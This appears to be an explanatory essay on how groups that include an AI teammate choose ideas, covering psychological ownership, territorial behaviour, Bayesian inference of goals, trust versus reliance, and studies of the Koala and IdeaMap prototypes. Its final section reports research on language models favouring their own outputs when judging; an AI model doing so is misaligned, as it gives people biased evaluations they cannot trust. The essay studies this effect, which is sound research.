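# Reading an AI teammate's intentions and trusting its reasons when a group chooses ideas

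## Choosing ideas in a group that includes an AI

Group brainstorming has two stages. In idea generation, people produce as many candidate answers to a problem as they can. In idea selection, they pick the few to take forward, perhaps to show a client or to prototype. Groups often repeat both stages several times. In recent years, researchers and software companies have begun to add large language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to text, to these groups. An AI teammate is an AI system that proposes, supports or chooses ideas, as well as answering requests. The other members therefore have to judge what it is trying to achieve, whether it is attached to an idea, and how far to believe the reasons it gives.

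Choosing ideas is difficult even without an AI. *FlexMind* (2025), which presents a language-model tool for developing ideas, reports from earlier research that novices and experts alike can struggle to predict which ideas will succeed, and that they often favour conventional, practical ideas over novel ones. In groups, people also rarely settle on the same idea unprompted. *Designing Support for Human-AI Idea Selection*, a 2025 workshop paper by Young-Ng, Zhu and colleagues, gives self-interest, team power dynamics and ownership over ideas as reasons. Ownership here mostly means the feeling that an idea is one's own, which psychologists call psychological ownership.

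Some office software already lets groups work with an AI. In the workplace chat program Slack, anyone in a channel can use Claude Tag to hand a task to the model Claude, and the whole channel can see the exchange (Anthropic, *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*). Fortune (2026), reporting the launch in June, contrasted this visible team member with Slack's own private assistant. OpenAI tried group chats in ChatGPT, with a model that decided when to respond and when to stay quiet, but began winding them down on July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Anthropic lists mostly routine uses for Claude Tag, such as fixing bugs and turning threads into documents. The evidence on choosing ideas comes from research prototypes.

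### One session, step by step

In an invented session, a designer, an engineer and a researcher want to make hybrid meetings better for colleagues who join remotely. They type in a chat that includes an AI, and anyone can post ideas to a shared board beside it. In the first twenty minutes the AI posts eight ideas, several at a time, and the three people post six in total. Then the group has to narrow them down to three. The engineer writes that he likes the designer's plan for a rotating remote host. The AI writes in favour of one of its own ideas and adds a detail to another. The researcher deletes some duplicates. Time runs short, and three ideas remain on the board.

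The AI in this session receives only text. In the prototype that Young-Ng and colleagues built, a program puts each human message into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and relays the reply to the chat. The prompt doesn't include pauses, glances at the boss or the flat tone of someone giving up a favourite idea. The three people also lose these cues if they only type, but they share conventions for reading one another's messages and may have worked together for years. They have no such conventions or history with the AI. Young-Ng and colleagues observe that an AI's status is not naturally visible to its human teammates, and that it is unclear how people interpret its actions as social cues.

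Even the timing of an AI's messages is a poor clue to its aims. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI facilitator that checked a group's chat every ten seconds. When there was a new message, GPT-5 scored each of three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message presenting an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, a second call to GPT-5 wrote the message. If somebody had typed in the meantime, the program dropped the draft and started again. The researchers set the threshold using a scoring guide and tested it on pilot conversations, so that the facilitator would interrupt neither too much nor too little. A teammate who saw it speak up often might have called it eager, but a lower threshold would have given the same impression.

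A study at IBM resembles the invented session, except that it had no board. Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, put an agent called Koala, which ran on Llama 2, into Slack channels with six groups of three employees. Each group held three sessions on different topics: one without the AI, one in which Koala replied only on request, and one in which it could also contribute unasked. At the end of each session, the people picked three ideas to recommend to an imaginary client. The researchers then coded each step in an idea's development as proposing it, supporting it, objecting to it, refining it or selecting it as final.

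The twelve sessions with Koala produced 171 ideas, of which 36 became final. Koala proposed 124 ideas (73 percent), but only a third of the final ones. Roughly one in ten of its ideas became final, compared with about half of the human ones. Nearly half of all the ideas received no further attention. Of the final ideas, 89 percent had at least one supporting remark, compared with 33 percent of the rest, though this may simply mean that people praise what they already intend to pick.

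Koala, by contrast, mostly supported ideas that the group later dropped. Muller and colleagues also counted how often the same participant acted on an idea twice in a row, for example by proposing it and then backing it. Koala did so 126 times on ideas that failed and 12 times on ideas that became final. In a human colleague, such persistence might look like attachment to the idea. The transcripts cannot show whether anyone in the groups saw Koala that way. A model that produces far more text than anyone else will also produce more repeated support.

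### Two questions and a pilot

Young-Ng and colleagues ask how people know when an AI wants to own an idea, and whether an AI always has to explain its selections before people find it credible or trustworthy. The first question is about ownership claims, meaning behaviour that signals "this idea is mine" or "I want it chosen because it is mine". It assumes that a want underlies the behaviour, which nobody can take for granted with a language model. The second question is about the selection rationale, the reasons an AI states for choosing or rejecting an idea.

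Research on teamwork gives the first question some support. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) turned an earlier list of eight traits that make a good partner in joint work into a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems. The first trait is observability, which means making one's current state and intentions transparent. A high score would show that people find the AI a good partner, but not that they have read its goal correctly. That depends on legibility, which is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. To test legibility, a researcher has to know the goal and compare it with the observer's guess.

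Young-Ng and colleagues piloted a prototype called IdeaMap to explore what people want from an AI at the selection stage. IdeaMap combined a chatroom with a map of posted ideas, and linked and clustered ideas with similar meanings on the map. The AI collaborator, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, could suggest ideas in the chat and post them to the map. It could not edit or delete anything, because the researchers wanted the human users to keep full control over the final output.

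The 12 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from local university networks, and all had experience with AI. They attended in pairs for 90-minute sessions. After a five-minute tutorial, each person worked alone with the AI for ten minutes, and then the pair worked with it for fifteen. The topics were survival in a desert and survival on the moon, modelled on a NASA team-building exercise. Participants brainstormed in the chat, posted the good ideas to the map and then narrowed them down to the best. Each session also included an hour-long design workshop, where participants wrote digital sticky notes about the features an AI collaborator should have and how far it should be involved in selection. The researchers sorted the notes into themes.

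Most of the 12 participants wanted a more passive AI during selection. By the participant numbers in the paper, nine preferred this when one person works with the AI, and eight when several people do. They also wanted people to control the final set of ideas. Two doubted that an AI could select ideas well, two were unsure whether it was trustworthy, and two preferred groups with several people so that a human could verify its selections. They saw more use for the AI earlier in the process. Four suggested that it filter and combine similar ideas, four that it mediate when human teammates disagree, and four that it prompt quiet members to contribute.

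One participant said that picking an AI-generated idea made them more confident in the decision because it felt like agreeing with the AI. Two others expected that an AI that explained its selections would strengthen this effect and seem more trustworthy. One of them had doubted the AI's ability to select ideas, and the other had doubted its trustworthiness. People who distrust an AI may well ask for its reasons first, but these two were predicting their own reactions, and the pilot did not compare an AI that explained its selections with one that didn't.

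The pilot therefore records what participants wanted and tests neither question. No participant had to guess whether the AI favoured an idea, and the researchers did not vary whether it gave reasons. The AI could not remove ideas from the map, so participants' opinions about involving AI in the final selection were partly about something they had not tried. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the systems of 2026, so doubts about its competence may not apply to newer systems. Young-Ng and colleagues described a more formal study as their next step and proposed to work on social translucence, a design approach that makes people's activity visible to one another, but the group does not appear to have followed up with such a study.

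### Whether a passive AI is the better teammate

Later work gives some support to the wish for a passive AI. *Designing AI for team ideation* (2025) distinguishes an active AI, which contributes on its own initiative, from a passive one, which responds only to human input, and reports that there is limited empirical evidence that the active style helps. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams helped design their own assistant. The first version pushed ideas unasked, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version answered only when someone asked. Teams felt less anxious and more in control with it, and fewer than a quarter of their final ideas came from the AI. The two versions came from different stages of the design work, so other changes between them may have contributed.

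However, the AI behavior people find comfortable may differ from the behavior that helps them decide. Córdova and colleagues built a GPT-5 facilitator that spoke without waiting to be asked, and tested it with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three job candidates, and each member held some information that the other two lacked, so the group could identify the right candidate only by pooling what they knew. Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups agreed on the right candidate. When it wrote to each member privately, 26 of 46 did, and the result was the same when it wrote to the whole group. The facilitator had no candidate to promote and was not given the right answer. An active AI that manages the discussion differs from one that pushes ideas, and participants in the IdeaMap pilot seem to have made much the same distinction, as they welcomed mediation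 and prompts to quiet members.

Control over the final choice also affects team climate. In *Team Climate in Team-AI Collaboration*, Zercher, Jussupow and Heinzl (2025) had 85 people in 35 teams make a decision with a generative AI. Team climate improved when people felt that the decision belonged to the humans. AI ownership of the decision had no significant effect overall, but it improved the climate where members saw the AI as a teammate. The study examined who owns a decision, which is separate from whose idea wins, and a pleasant climate does not show that a team chose well.

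### Trust, credibility and reliance

The question about explanations treats "credible" and "trustworthy" as the same, and studies of AI advice often confuse either one with whether people follow the advice. Credibility is the judgement that a source, or something it has stated, deserves belief. Researchers usually measure it by having people rate the source's expertise and honesty. Trust is the broader belief that people can depend on the AI's contribution when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure this with questionnaires too. A person can find one argument from an AI credible and still not trust the AI with the next decision.

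Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's recommendation. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final choice matches the AI's, but this also counts people who would have made the same choice anyway. A more informative measure is switching, in which the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again, and the researcher counts how often the person changes to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that neither measure shows whether the person was right to follow the AI.

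Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. To measure these, a researcher must know whether the AI was correct in each case and, preferably, what the person thought before seeing its advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer, received the AI's advice, and then answered again. Raees and Papangelis still found the measures fragmented, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

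An example with invented numbers shows how the measures can diverge. An AI recommends keeping or dropping each of ten ideas, and later trials show that six of its verdicts were right. One group sees only the verdicts, while another also sees a fluent paragraph of reasons for each.

| Measure | Verdicts alone | Verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Verdicts followed | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
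| Right verdicts rejected | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Correct decisions | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When the AI gives reasons, trust and reliance both go up, and under-reliance disappears. But the group makes two more mistakes than before because it no longer catches the AI's errors. If a study reported only the first two rows, the explanations would look like a success.

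The last three rows exist only because somebody ran the trials. A group choosing among new ideas can't check at the time which ones are best, and often never finds out how the ideas it dropped would have done. Researchers therefore need an outside standard, such as expert ratings, later results or a task with a built-in right answer, like the hiring exercise of Córdova and colleagues. Without one, they can still measure whether people trust and follow an AI's choice of ideas, but not whether people are right to do so.

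## How people claim an idea and how others infer the claim from behaviour

When the designer in the invented session argues for her rotating remote host, her teammates have a fair idea of why, because they have seen colleagues fight for an idea and have probably done it themselves. Organisational researchers have studied this behaviour since around 2000, with only people as owners and observers. Their findings describe how people behave when they claim an idea, and teammates may well look for the same behaviour in an AI.

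### The feeling that an idea is one's own

In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2003) apply the term psychological ownership to all or part of an object or idea. Avey et al. (2009) note that this state includes what people think and believe about the thing. It does not depend on legal ownership. *Development of a Japanese version of the Psychological Ownership Scale* gives the example of an employee who may strongly feel that their desk at work is theirs, although the employer owns it.

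Pierce, Dirks and Kostova (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, separate why people come to feel ownership (the roots) from how they come to feel it (the routes). The roots are people's desires to have an effect on the world, to know and express who they are, and to have a place of their own. The routes are experiences with the thing itself. *Participatory modeling from a stakeholder perspective*, which applies the theory to experts who build models together, lists these as controlling the thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it through labour or time.

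Suppose the designer spent a weekend working out the rota for her remote host, knows why a similar plan failed in her last team, and wrote the wording on the board herself. She has then taken all three routes to feeling that she owns the idea. She would probably feel less ownership of an idea she typed in ten seconds and forgot. The engineer did not propose the plan, but if he spends fifteen minutes fixing the schedule, he may also come to feel that part of it is his. The name beside an idea is therefore only a rough guide to who feels they own it.

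Each route also leaves signs that teammates can see, such as edits, hours of work and detailed knowledge. These signs are less informative when they come from a language model, because it can write a detailed defence of an idea within seconds, whoever proposed it. Teammates can therefore infer little from the detail about how much work went into the idea.

### Marking and defending an idea

A feeling of ownership is private, but other people can observe territorial behaviour. In *Territoriality in Organizations*, Brown, Lawrence and Robinson (2005) argue that members of organisations become territorial over ideas, roles and relationships as well as physical space, and that they use territorial behaviour to construct, communicate, maintain and restore a claim. Marking communicates the claim, for example when a designer puts her name on the slide or opens with "as I suggested on Monday". Defending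 maintains the claim, or restores it after somebody has encroached on it. The designer defends her idea if she refuses an edit, or objects when the engineer presents the plan to the boss as his own.

Gardner et al., in *Employee Guarding*, describe feelings of ownership as leading to this kind of behaviour. However, a person may feel strongly about an idea and keep quiet because the boss prefers another one, or may claim an idea without much attachment to it because a promotion depends on the credit. Marking is therefore evidence of felt ownership, but not proof.

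People often defend a claim after someone infringes on it. Brown and Robinson (2011), in *Reactions to Territorial Infringement*, examined how infringement leads to anger and then to what they call reactionary defences. Even a very small infringement can provoke a reaction. The Wisconsin School of Business describes a restaurant study in which diners customised their coffee, so that it would feel more like their own, and the waiter then moved it a few inches. The diners left earlier than they had planned and indicated that they might never return. The same research suggests that a customer who feels at home in a shop may be annoyed when the assistant offers to show "my" products.

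Owners can also overestimate how visible their claim is. NYIT's *New Research Reveals Consumers' Territorial Behavior* reports that highly narcissistic consumers believed others knew they felt ownership of an attractive product, even when nobody could have known. They were also more likely than other participants to react territorially when a stranger showed intimate knowledge of a pizza they felt was theirs. Detailed knowledge therefore signals ownership, whether or not the speaker means it to. An AI that elaborates on somebody's idea at length could send the same signal, although the study involved only people.

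There is still little research on territoriality at work. *Reflections on a (Failed) Launch* (2024), which looks back at the 2005 article, concludes that management researchers never really adopted the concept. Much of what they know about territoriality over ideas comes from a few experiments by Markus Baer and Graham Brown.

### Which changes an owner accepts

Baer and Brown (2012), in *Blind in one eye*, ran two experiments on how ownership affects the suggestions people adopt. They considered situations where someone shows their own ideas to a colleague, who suggests changes. An additive suggestion expands the ideas, for instance by giving the remote host a checklist, while a subtractive one removes something, such as dropping the rotation and keeping the same host every week.

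In both experiments in Washington University in St. Louis' *Let it go!* (2012), people who felt ownership accepted suggested additions and rejected suggested cuts. People with only a minimal investment were more likely to accept cuts and reject additions. The second experiment also tested why, and its results fitted a chain in which a cut gives the owner a sense of personal loss, the loss produces negative feelings, and those feelings lead the owner to reject the suggestion. This chain is less certain than the pattern of acceptance, because this type of statistical analysis cannot fully exclude another cause of both the feelings and the refusal.

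People who feel they own an idea may therefore seem open-minded while colleagues only add to it, but resist when colleagues start to cut. In group work, this tends to happen at idea selection, which consists largely of cutting. Even merging two similar ideas, one of the jobs that participants in the IdeaMap pilot wanted to hand to the AI, can add to one person's idea and take away from another's. Baer and Brown tested changes to an idea rather than its removal from a shortlist, so applying their findings to selection is an inference, though losing the whole idea would seem to be a larger loss.

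The experiments also suggest that teammates can detect ownership by proposing a cut to an idea and comparing the person's reaction with their reaction to an addition of similar merit. The comparison matters because someone who rejects the cut may have a good reason to think the idea fails without that part. Reactions to praise and small additions are weaker evidence of ownership, since many people who aren't owners welcome them too.

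### What a claim does to the people who hear it

Two later experiments looked instead at the people an owner asks for help. Brown and Baer (2015), in *Protecting the turf*, examined what they call control-oriented marking, in which the owner signals who controls the idea. Fradera (2015), in *Help me out*, reports that in the first experiment 230 students at a university in Singapore gave feedback on a proposal for promoting a restaurant. In one condition, the writer of the covering letter asked for input but added, "I consider this to be my proposal, not yours."

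Students who read this statement gave significantly less creative feedback than students whose letter left it out. Their comments were more mundane and straightforward, and they enjoyed the task less. Brown and Baer found that lower intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) explained the effect. Washington University in St. Louis' *Marking territory stifles workplace creativity* adds that people who were shown an idea that someone had marked as their own felt less responsible for how it turned out.

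The second experiment, with American students, showed that the effect depends on the reader. Before participants gave feedback, the researchers led some to think of themselves as independent, by telling them that they stood out from others and that this was an advantage. They led others to think about how they fit into society. Marking made feedback less creative in the independent group and more creative in the group that thought of itself as connected to others. Fradera reports the researchers' speculation that people who value harmony find criticism uncomfortable, but less so when the collaboration will clearly be short.

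The statement in the letter claimed authorship and also told readers that the proposal was not theirs. A milder remark such as "this one was mine" may do less damage, although in the university's account Baer warns that just saying "I consider this to be my idea" can have far-reaching consequences. The experiments measured how creative the feedback was, so they do not show whether marking makes a group more or less likely to select the idea. They also do not test whether marking reveals a sincere feeling, because the researchers decided which letters included the statement.

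Marking an idea can sometimes help. In *On the emergence of collective psychological ownership in new creative teams*, Gray, Knight and Baer studied teams that form around one person's existing idea, where the founder starts out feeling far more ownership than the recruits. They proposed that the founder's territorial marking can help the whole team come to feel that the idea is theirs, and data from 79 teams generally supported their model. This differs from a colleague marking one of fourteen competing ideas on a board, because the founder's team exists to pursue the marked idea.

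Listeners may also draw more than one conclusion from the same claim. *Creative Star or Territorial Jerk?* proposes that coworkers see a person who claims a creative idea as having more creative potential, but also as territorial, and that both impressions affect whether they want to work with that person again. If so, researchers would need to ask teammates what they took a claim to mean, as well as whether they noticed it.

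### Reasoning from behaviour to goal

Observers see only behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would weigh them:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given". P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, how often someone with that goal would behave this way. The observer multiplies the two for every goal under consideration, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. The result for each goal is its posterior, the probability after the observation. People rarely calculate like this, but a sound judgement depends on both the prior and the likelihood.

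Robotics researchers have used this reasoning to design movements that people can interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two inferences that a human partner makes. Motion is legible if the partner can infer the robot's goal from it, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The paper's experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

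The conflict follows from their mathematical model. The model assumes that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. For each object that the robot might be reaching for, it adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and then subtracts the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The remainder is the detour that the robot has made if this object is its goal. Larger detours make the object a less plausible goal:

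P(object | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(object)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot wants the right-hand one of two objects standing side by side, and that an observer initially considers both equally likely to be its goal. Partway along the most direct path, the detour is 0 for the right-hand object and 1 for the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.73. If the robot swings out further to the right, the detours grow to 0.5 for the right-hand object and 2.5 for the left-hand one, and the probability of the right-hand object rises to 0.88. The exaggerated reach is more legible but less predictable, because someone who knew the goal would have expected the direct path. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* compares this to exaggeration in Disney animation and notes that here it emerges from the mathematics.

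Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its intention clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path and tested the resulting motions on novice users. Legibility increased significantly within the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and users grew significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

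The same distinction applies when a group chooses ideas. When an AI praises every idea on the board, its teammates can predict the tone of its next message, but they can't tell which idea it favours. If the designer offers to delete two of her own ideas to make room for the rotating host, nobody expects the offer, but it makes her preference clear at once. Like the robot's detour, it would make little sense if she had a different goal.

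However, the robot experiments involved a few physical targets, and the researchers knew the robot's goal because they had set it. Observers can also see how far a robot goes out of its way. A language model can add another enthusiastic paragraph with almost no effort, so extra text is weaker evidence of a goal than a physical detour. The model may also have no lasting preference among the ideas, in which case clearer behaviour would not reveal one.

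### A worked example

Someone proposes an idea and then supports it twice in a row. A teammate considers three explanations: the person is attached to the idea because it is theirs, thinks it is the best one on its merits, or is just talkative. The table gives assumed priors and likelihoods, first for a human colleague and then for an AI that writes a lot about everything.

| | Attached to it | Thinks it best | Merely talkative |
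|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of supporting it twice, person | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Posterior, person | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood of supporting it twice, talkative AI | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Posterior, talkative AI | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For the person, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.21, 0.12 and 0.04, which sum to 0.37, so the probability of attachment is 0.21/0.37, or 0.57. Attachment is now the most probable explanation because a person who was only chatting would seldom return to the same idea twice. For the AI, the products are 0.21, 0.18 and 0.24, which sum to 0.63, so the probability of attachment rises only from 0.30 to 0.33. Talkativeness is still the most probable explanation for the AI, even though it behaved exactly as the person did, because a talkative AI would often have done so anyway.

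The example shows that an observer can reason well and still be wrong. A teammate who has little experience with AI, and so uses the likelihoods for a person, will put the probability that the AI is attached to its idea at 0.57 instead of 0.33. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who starts with a prior of 0.02 for attachment, and splits the rest equally between the other two explanations, will reach about 0.023 after seeing the AI support its idea twice. Two people can therefore read the same messages and reach very different conclusions. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually judge an AI's motives.

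Repeated support from the AI for its idea will not settle the question. The observer can multiply the likelihoods again for each new message only if the messages are independent of one another once the goal is fixed. They may not be, because a model that receives the whole conversation with each new message also receives its own earlier support, and may keep supporting the idea for that reason alone.

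It helps more to find a situation in which the three explanations lead to different behaviour. For instance, the researcher could show that a rival idea does the same job at half the cost. In this example, the assumed chance of still backing the original idea is 0.8 if attachment is the explanation and 0.2 if either of the others is. If the person still backs it, the probability of attachment rises from 0.57 to 0.84. If the AI still backs it, the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.67. This test can distinguish attachment from the other two explanations, but it cannot distinguish a belief in the idea's merits from talkativeness.

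The observer can look at how the AI treats everyone else's ideas. Suppose it praised four other ideas just as warmly in the same ten minutes. If the chance of such praise is 0.1 for a teammate attached to its idea, 0.2 for one who thinks its own idea is best and 0.8 for one who is merely talkative, then the probability that the AI is merely talkative rises from 0.38 to 0.77. If the AI had supported only one idea and given reasons that changed when the facts changed, that would have suggested it was judging the idea on its merits.

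Attachment to an idea and sincere belief in its merit are harder to tell apart in people, because owners often do think their ideas are good. The group could test for attachment by letting somebody else take over the idea and receive the credit. A colleague who cares only about quality should still support it, while one who is attached may mind. Proposing a cut to the idea is a similar test, given what Baer and Brown found. Both tests are less clear with an AI, which may accept edits and give away credit readily because its developers trained it to be agreeable. A clearer test is to show the model the same ideas in a fresh conversation with no record of who proposed them. If its support depended on authorship, it should weaken. Researchers use similar comparisons to test for self-preference.

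The calculation also covers only the explanations that the observer thought of. For example, somebody may have instructed the AI in its prompt to argue for its proposals to keep the discussion lively. The AI would then look attached to them in most of these tests, but the goal would belong to whoever wrote the instruction. Colleagues can also have hidden instructions, such as from a manager, but a group that uses an AI can sometimes read its prompt.

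### Repeated support in the Koala transcripts

IBM's sessions with Koala, the Llama 2 agent, allow a comparison with real behaviour. Muller and colleagues defined a run as two successive actions by the same participant on an idea, and counted runs for both the people and Koala.

| | Runs on final ideas | Runs on nonfinal ideas | Share of runs on final ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 9 | 73% |
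| Koala | 12 | 126 | 9% |

Final ideas made up 21 percent of the total, so about 21 percent of runs would have landed on them by chance. People's runs landed on final ideas far more often than that, and Koala's less than half as often. The difference was statistically significant, even after Muller and colleagues divided the human counts by three to allow for the three people in each group. A teammate trying to guess which ideas would survive could have learned a good deal from a person's repeated support, while repeated support from Koala would have been, if anything, a sign that the idea would fail.

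These figures measure the link between repeated action and the group's choice. They do not measure conviction, partly because supporting someone else's idea twice also counts as a run. For example, an engineer who backs the designer's plan twice in a row adds to the human count without claiming the plan as their own.

Another problem is that the count partly includes the outcome it seems to predict. As the researchers describe it, a run can also consist of supporting an idea and then selecting it as final. Only final ideas can have such runs, and people made the final choices, so some of the 24 human runs on final ideas may just be a person saying "I like this one" and then picking it. Koala's counts of 12 and 126 come from an agent whose preferences carried less weight in the decision. If the group had let Koala pick the three ideas, its runs might have matched the final list much better,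 without any change in how attached it was.

Some of the paper's counts also conflict. It reports that 82 ideas in total received no further attention from anyone, but also that 84 of Koala's ideas alone went undiscussed. The discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between people and Koala, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

The transcripts contain some evidence on which of the three explanations fits Koala. In the first session, it engaged with almost all of the 14 ideas in the researchers' diagram, while each person engaged with only one, two or four. For roughly the second half of that conversation, only Koala kept suggesting new ideas, while the people mostly refined and reacted to earlier ones. Based on the worked example, an observer would expect such unselective activity from a merely talkative AI. But this is one session, and Muller and colleagues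 stress that no session was typical.

In the survey, everyone in these groups preferred brainstorming with the AI to brainstorming without it, so whatever they thought of Koala's persistence, it did not put them off having an AI in the group. Repeated action by one participant also did not always keep others away from an idea. Of the 36 final ideas, 20 had both a run of actions by a single participant and some collaboration between a person and Koala. Territorial claims like those Brown and Baer studied would have discouraged some colleagues from contributing, so many of these runs were probably milder.

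To learn whether runs reflect conviction, researchers would need to measure conviction separately. Before the group chooses, they could privately ask each person how much every idea feels like their own and how good they think it is, then check which rating predicts repeated support. This questionnaire would not work for Koala, because its answers would be more generated text from the same model. Researchers can instead keep the ideas fixed, change only the supposed author's name, and see whether the model's choices change.

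## Whether a language model favours its own ideas

An AI teammate that keeps returning to its own proposal may be following its instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the model Llama-3.3-70B written personalities that were cautious, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Each copy chose repeatedly among nine numbered locations, where higher numbers offered larger rewards but more danger. The average choice was 3.1 for the cautious copies, 4.5 for the neutral ones and 7.2 for the risk-seeking ones. A prompt that tells an AI to champion its own proposals could probably shift its behaviour in the same way.

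Training also leaves a model with consistent preferences. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick the 20 most useful story elements from a list of 200, 30 times over. A simple classifier identified the right model from its picks alone in 50.7 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent by guessing. A model with consistent preferences may well propose the kind of idea it rates highly, and so support its own ideas regardless of who it thinks proposed them.

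The conversation itself adds another influence, because the model's earlier praise for an idea is part of the text it responds to.

### A disposition or a wish

These influences can give a model a behavioural disposition, meaning a tendency to support certain ideas under certain conditions. A wish usually also involves caring about the outcome. The designer who wants her remote host to win will be disappointed if it loses. Experiments on a model's choices can reveal a disposition but don't measure whether the model feels anything.

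Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is enough to justify talk of goals. Daniel Dennett argued that it can be. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. The observer may keep talking this way as long as the predictions succeed. People take this stance when they play against a chess computer and assume it wants to win, which is far more practical than tracing its program. By this standard, it is acceptable to say "the AI wants its own idea chosen" if that assumption predicts what the AI will do next.

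The opposing view is that talk of goals misdescribes how a language model produces text. The model computes which words are likely to come next, and it learned to do so largely from human writing, in which people often defend their own ideas. It could therefore write like a colleague attached to an idea without having any aim that lasts beyond the reply. Defenders of such talk can answer that a mechanism does not rule out goals, since brains have mechanisms too. For a group choosing ideas, the practical issue is whether the AI supports its idea consistently across situations, as a person who wanted it to win would tend to do.

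Researchers can measure favouritism without settling this dispute. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) stress that they use "self" in an empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

### Separating authorship from quality

Self-preference is the chance that a model chooses an idea when it is the model's own, minus the chance that it chooses the same idea when it is someone else's, with quality held fixed:

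self-preference = P(chosen | own) − P(chosen | another's)

A value of 0.10 means that authorship alone makes the model ten percentage points more likely to choose the idea. This effect is hard to measure because the same idea can't really have two authors. Researchers therefore either compare the model's idea with an equally good one from another source, or keep the idea the same and change the author label.

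Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each to compare its own news summaries, one at a time, with a summary by another model or a person. All three disproportionately favoured their own summaries, even though the prompt did not reveal who had written them. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that the models favoured their text because they recognised it, although the researchers note that the correlation does not prove this.

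However, a model may also choose its own text because that text is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 100 pairs of ideas, each with one of its own and one from another model, and chooses its own 70 times. If independent experts prefer the model's idea in 60 of the pairs, a perfect judge would also have chosen it 60 times. The apparent bias is then 10 percentage points, down from 20 when measured against an even split.

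Even those ten points may not be due to authorship. In the 40 pairs where the model's idea was worse, the model still chose it 16 times. It may have judged these topics poorly for the same reason that its ideas about them were weak. To check, the researcher replaced the model's idea in each of these pairs with an equally weak one from a third model. The model chose the replacement 14 times. Authorship therefore explains only 2 of the 16 mistakes, a self-preference of five points in these 40 pairs.

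Researchers introduced these corrections in stages. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models show more self-preference, but much of it occurs when their own answers really are better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues added the replacement test and applied it to four earlier sets of experiments. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the preference the judges showed for similarly poor responses from other models.

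The original news-summary results reversed under this test. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which summary in each pair was better, and looked at the pairs where GPT-4's summary was worse. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-3.5 showed a similar reversal.

Some self-preference remained elsewhere, mostly in larger models. On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers 23 points more than other models' wrong answers. The correction removed nearly all of the measured bias in mathematics but less of it on open-ended tasks. Choosing ideas is also open-ended, so more bias may remain there, but other language models supplied the quality labels for the open-ended tasks, and those labels are uncertain.

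### With and without the author's name

The experiment by Chae and colleagues is closer to idea selection and used models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each of the ten models rated all 300 sets of story elements on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Every model had picked from the same prewritten sentences, so none could recognise its own wording.

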